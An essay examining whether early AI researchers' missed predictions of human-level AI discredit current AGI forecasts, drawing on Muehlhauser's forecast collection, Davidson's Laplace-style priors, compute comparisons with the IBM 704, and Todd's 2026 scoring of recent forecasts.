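Nobody disputes that the founders missed their dates. Whether those misses discredit today's AGI forecasts depends on how much they show about forecasters in general, and on whether today's forecasters resemble the founders in the ways that matter. Even if the misses do discredit today's forecasts, a worthless forecast is no reason to think that AGI is either near or far off.

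### How large the record is

Muehlhauser began his 2016 study because he kept encountering the argument that people had repeatedly over-hyped AI, so current projections were probably too optimistic as well. He traced the famous forecasts to their sources and sorted a collection of 65 forecasts by who had made them.

| Who made the forecast | Number |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
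| A close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s | 18 |
| People interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Others | 19 |

(Muehlhauser prints 29 for "others", but his total of 65 requires 19.)

The warning from history depends mostly on the five forecasts in the top row. They came from a few people who knew one another's work and shared assumptions, including the belief that existing computers were nearly powerful enough. If the forecasts failed because of the same false belief, counting them as five separate mistakes exaggerates the evidence.

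Muehlhauser found only one clear wave of premature forecasts of human-level AI before the 1990s, because the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems. The record would look worse if researchers had made the same mistake every decade.

Counting missed deadlines is also misleading. Until somebody builds human-level AI, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, however good forecasters are as a group, and nobody can score the later dates yet. In Michie's 1972 survey, 59% of the computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within fifty years, which ended in 2022. The other 42% expected it to take longer, and nothing has refuted them, so a list of failed predictions would leave them out.

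The pattern of the forecasters' answers is better evidence against them. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. If people give the same interval whenever they are asked, their answers probably depend little on the state of the technology. But Armstrong and Sotala used much the same collection of forecasts as Muehlhauser. It is not a fair sample, and Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

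### Why the Dartmouth group was confident

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had about as much expertise as anyone could have in a field that did not exist yet. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) try to work out why the organisers expected the problem to be manageable. They warn that past mistakes look obvious in hindsight, so a fair judge should use only what people knew in 1955.

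The organisers had often taken a complicated problem, built a simple model of it and improved the model until it was useful. Human language looked like another such problem. Logic and information theory had advanced quickly, and computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people had been able to do. Nobody had good reason to suspect that reading an ordinary English sentence would be much harder.

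The organisers compared AI with problems they had already solved. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this was an implicit use of the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases rather than from its own details. A present-day sceptic who compares AGI forecasts with forecasts that failed uses the same method with different cases. One reader of the case study suggested a third comparison, with ambitious scientific and industrial projects, because the proposal had specified a scope, a staff and a schedule. Such projects include Japan's Fifth Generation project, which failed, and the Manhattan Project, which succeeded. The outside view provides no way to tell which comparison is right, and the choice largely determines the forecast.

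Armstrong and colleagues think the group could have been more cautious even at the time. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to be intelligent had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Their conclusion that the predictions turned out very wrong is too harsh on the proposal, which promised only a significant advance on at least one of its problems.

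Their explanation is more useful than their verdict. They argue that the group understood certain concepts informally, could capture part of that understanding in a formal model, and so assumed it could capture all of it. Nobody has ever fully formalized our understanding of language, and the systems that finally handled language well learned from text instead. The mistake is therefore evidence against forecasts that rely on writing out intelligence rule by rule, but it is much less relevant to forecasts that rely on learning.

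### Was computing power the missing ingredient?

Turing and the Dartmouth group thought existing computers were nearly good enough, and in 1961 Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory might possibly match a person in fairly broad areas. The 704 could do up to 12,000 floating-point additions a second. Computer History Wiki's *IBM 704* gives 240 microseconds for a basic multiplication, or about 4,000 a second. Training a neural network takes roughly as many multiplications as additions, so 12,000 operations a second is a generous estimate of the 704's speed at that task.

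According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is the one for Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 704 would have needed

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 12,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10²² seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ years

That is nearly 100,000 times the age of the universe. IBM made fewer than 140 of these machines, and all of them together would have needed about ten trillion years, even without the breakdowns that each one had about every eight hours. The figure for Grok 4 is an estimate, and when developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes has to infer the amount of training from a model's performance. But even if the figure were a thousand times too high, the job would not have been feasible in 1960.

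Using a trained model takes far less computing than training it, but a 704 would still have been too slow to run Llama 3.1 in Turing's five-minute game. Llama 3.1, one of the models that met Turing's 70% limit, has 405 billion weights. Producing each word, or piece of a word, takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 810 billion operations. A 704 would have needed a little over two years to do that, and more than twenty years to produce a ten-word reply.

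Hans Moravec had long argued that a lack of computing power held AI back. In the late 1990s he estimated how much a machine would need, starting from the retina because researchers understood it fairly well. He judged that a program would need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing tissue, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain, about eight billion times the speed of a 704. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, and a single high-end graphics card now comes close to it. Weight is a crude way to compare tissues, but the estimate at least showed how implausible Minsky's hopes for the 704 had been.

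The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued more broadly in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into programs, which helped for a while and then held progress back. General methods that could make use of more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. His examples were chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision. Geoffrey Hinton said something similar about language in a 2018 lecture, according to an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026). Hinton said that the systems that worked best started with no linguistic knowledge and ended up with plenty, but that "it wasn't put in by people".

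The opposing view is that AI mainly lacked ideas. McCarthy thought so when he said the field needed 1.7 Einsteins before it needed any of the Manhattan Project. If the researchers of 1960 had been given a computer a trillion times faster, their search programs, with 30 options at each step, could have looked only about eight steps further in the same time. That would have made an enormous difference in chess, but it would not have helped a translation program with six rules or a perceptron that could adjust only one layer of weights.

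The 1980s provide a partial test. According to a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. On their account, two decades of faster computers had not brought general intelligence much closer.

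Better methods still matter. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses a statement from Anthropic that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a fifth of the figure for Grok 4, and that many took considerably fewer. According to a reply to the post, these included models that advanced the state of the art. This shows that developers can get much more from the same amount of computing power than they could in 1960, when even an unlimited supply would have been little use to a perceptron. It doesn't show that computing power has stopped mattering, because Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

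Sutton's argument and McCarthy's are largely compatible. Researchers had to invent the learning methods that improve with more computing, and faster computers let them test more ideas. The founders lacked both the machines and the methods, and having only one would have left most of their goals out of reach.

This weakens the claim that today's forecasters are in the founders' position. The founders overestimated what their computers could do by a factor we can now roughly calculate, and nobody in 2026 is making that mistake. But the founders believed they had enough computing power, and today's forecasters could also be missing something, such as a way for machines to store new long-term memories or manage a long project reliably, or something nobody has thought of.

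### Seventy years without success

Someone who trusts neither the founders nor today's forecasters can start from the fact that researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since 1956 and have not built AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should conclude if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

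Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with an unknown but constant chance of happening. Suppose all we know about the sun is that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n years of failure.

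That can't be right for the early years, because it gives researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

Davidson therefore let the starting chance vary. In the version that he preferred, if the chance in the first year is 1/m, then after n failed years the chance in the next year is 1/(n + m). To find the chance over k more years, we multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

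(n + m − 1)/(n + m) × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) × … × (n + m + k − 2)/(n + m + k − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + m − 1)/(n + m + k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

k/(n + m + k − 1)

In 2026, n is 70. For the next ten years, a starting chance of 1 in 300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%, and Laplace's starting chance of 1 in 2 gives 10/81, or 12.3%. The table adds two other values and compares the results with what the formula would have given in 1956.

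| Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years, as of 1956 | Chance of 70 years without success | Chance within ten years, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 59% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 81% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 93% | 0.9% |

After seventy years of failure, the optimist in the top row has to lower their estimate sharply. Someone who started at 1 in 300 barely has to change theirs, because they already thought a long wait was likely. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI in the near future. A very low estimate of that chance has to come mainly from believing, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

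To choose among the rows, Davidson looked at other ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had pursued. In one list of eleven successes, the median time to completion was 75 years. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, but called all his arguments for it fairly weak.

A reader of Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, objected that he might be counting the failure to build AGI twice. We know that AGI is a highly ambitious goal partly because nobody has reached it in decades, so it would be a mistake to choose a low starting chance for that reason and then lower it again for the same failure. Davidson replied that AGI should have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range, in which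 case his estimates were too low.

In the same exchange, he showed that a more hopeful starting point can produce a less hopeful forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise used Laplace's rule, which sets the chance of success in the first year at 1 in 2. By 2026, the lack of success would have raised the chance that AGI was impossible to about 95%, leaving less than a 1% chance of AGI in the next ten years. If the first-year chance were 1 in 100 instead, the figures would be about 30% and 4%. The lack of success should therefore bring anyone who was sure that AGI would be easy, if it was possible at all, close to giving up, but it gives people who expected it to be hard much less reason to.

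### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every year equal weight, including 1957, when only a handful of people worked on AI. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If success depends on effort rather than elapsed time, a decade of rapid growth counts as many more attempts than a decade of slow growth.

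In 2021, Davidson also estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 in three ways. Counting by years gave a central estimate of 4%, counting by researchers' working time gave 8%, and counting by computing power gave 15%. He combined the three, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success. This is wrong for a project with many stages, because nobody can complete the last stage in the first year. When Davidson tested models with several stages, they gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the formula's. By then, under those models, only one stage might be left.

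A more serious omission is the state of the technology. The person in isolation would give the same answer in 2026 whether the best program was still playing checkers or had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately and named it as a weakness. He thought leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of 2021 were far less capable than AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it now probably makes them too low.

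The 2.6%, or odds of about 1 to 37, is therefore better treated as a starting point than as a forecast. If the progress of the 2020s is three times as likely in a world where AGI is less than ten years away as in one where it isn't, the odds become 3 to 37, or about 7.5%. If it is twenty times as likely, they become 20 to 37, or 35%. Both multipliers are made up, but the two answers differ by much more than most of the rows in the table do. Anyone defending a date, early or late, has to argue mainly about what recent progress shows, and the missed dates of the 1960s are little help with that.

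### The opposite error

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take between six and eighteen months would have done pretty well.

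Todd scored his own forecasts as well, most of which were more bullish than average.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
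| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd dates the first solution to September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November. The median was off by about 28 years, almost as much as Simon and Newell's prediction about chess. Todd himself had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

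He traces some of his errors to a simple mistake about growth. When a model's score on a hard test rose from 2% to 4%, he tended to think of the change as two points rather than a doubling. A comparable step from 10% would take the score to 20%. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. Shannon had warned in 1963 about straight-line forecasts.

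Todd's results are enough to refute the general claim that AI forecasts are always too optimistic, but they don't show that AGI will arrive sooner than people expect. They cover 18 months and mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a known way to score the answers, while AGI would also have to do work that has neither. Todd had a personal interest in the outcome, since many readers had accused him of repeating company hype in his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030, but he reports his own misses in detail.

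Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. People who expected machines to replace particular workers have sometimes been much too early. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at reading scans. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has since admitted his forecast about radiologists' jobs was wrong.

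Sceptics could also be right about the dates for bad reasons. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By that theorem, any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser asks why the same theorem would not rule out an intelligent brain, and finds no answer in Taube's book. Human-level AI did not arrive in the following decades, but that did not make Taube's argument any better. The history of missed dates is therefore a poor guide to which sceptics to trust or which optimists to distrust now.

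### Checks that would have helped both times

The most useful habit for improving the forecasts of both the 1950s and 2025 would have been to test whether a demonstration extended to harder cases, preferably ones its makers did not choose. Testing the Georgetown-IBM program on one page from a Russian chemistry journal in 1954 would have shown how little it could translate. The same check would have helped people who underestimated AI. Todd had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. When OpenAI gave its model open problems, the model solved enough of them to show that its ability extended further than most people had expected.

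A test at one level of difficulty isn't enough to reveal a combinatorial explosion. Raising the difficulty step by step shows where performance falls off, and repeating the test on the next system shows whether that point has moved. METR does this for software by measuring how long a task AI can complete. The Logic Theorist would have done badly on such a test, but AI models now handle longer tasks every few months. This is good evidence about software and much weaker evidence about nursing or running a company, where nobody has a comparable measure.

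Forecasters can also say what their date depends on and whether anyone can measure that. The founders relied on their computers being powerful enough, but they had no estimate of how much power was needed. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was rough, but other people could check his reasoning and track how close computers were getting. If a forecast depends on a future insight, nobody can track progress toward it. The forecaster can still be right, but should admit to having little idea when the insight will come.

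Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to forecast abilities and their effects separately, as Simon did in 1960. A hospital may keep its radiologists after a program matches them at reading scans, because they have other duties and somebody has to be responsible for the diagnosis. Most of the progress AI made in 2025 and 2026 did not show up in employment figures, and there was far less disruption than benchmarks alone would have led people to expect.

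A single date also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Good gave ranges, but they were too narrow, and the last ended in 2004. By Todd's count, the outcomes of three of the formal forecasts he made in August 2025 fell within his stated ranges, while two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to tell whether a forecaster's ranges are generally wide enough, but Muehlhauser's collection also contains just five from all the earliest AI scientists combined.
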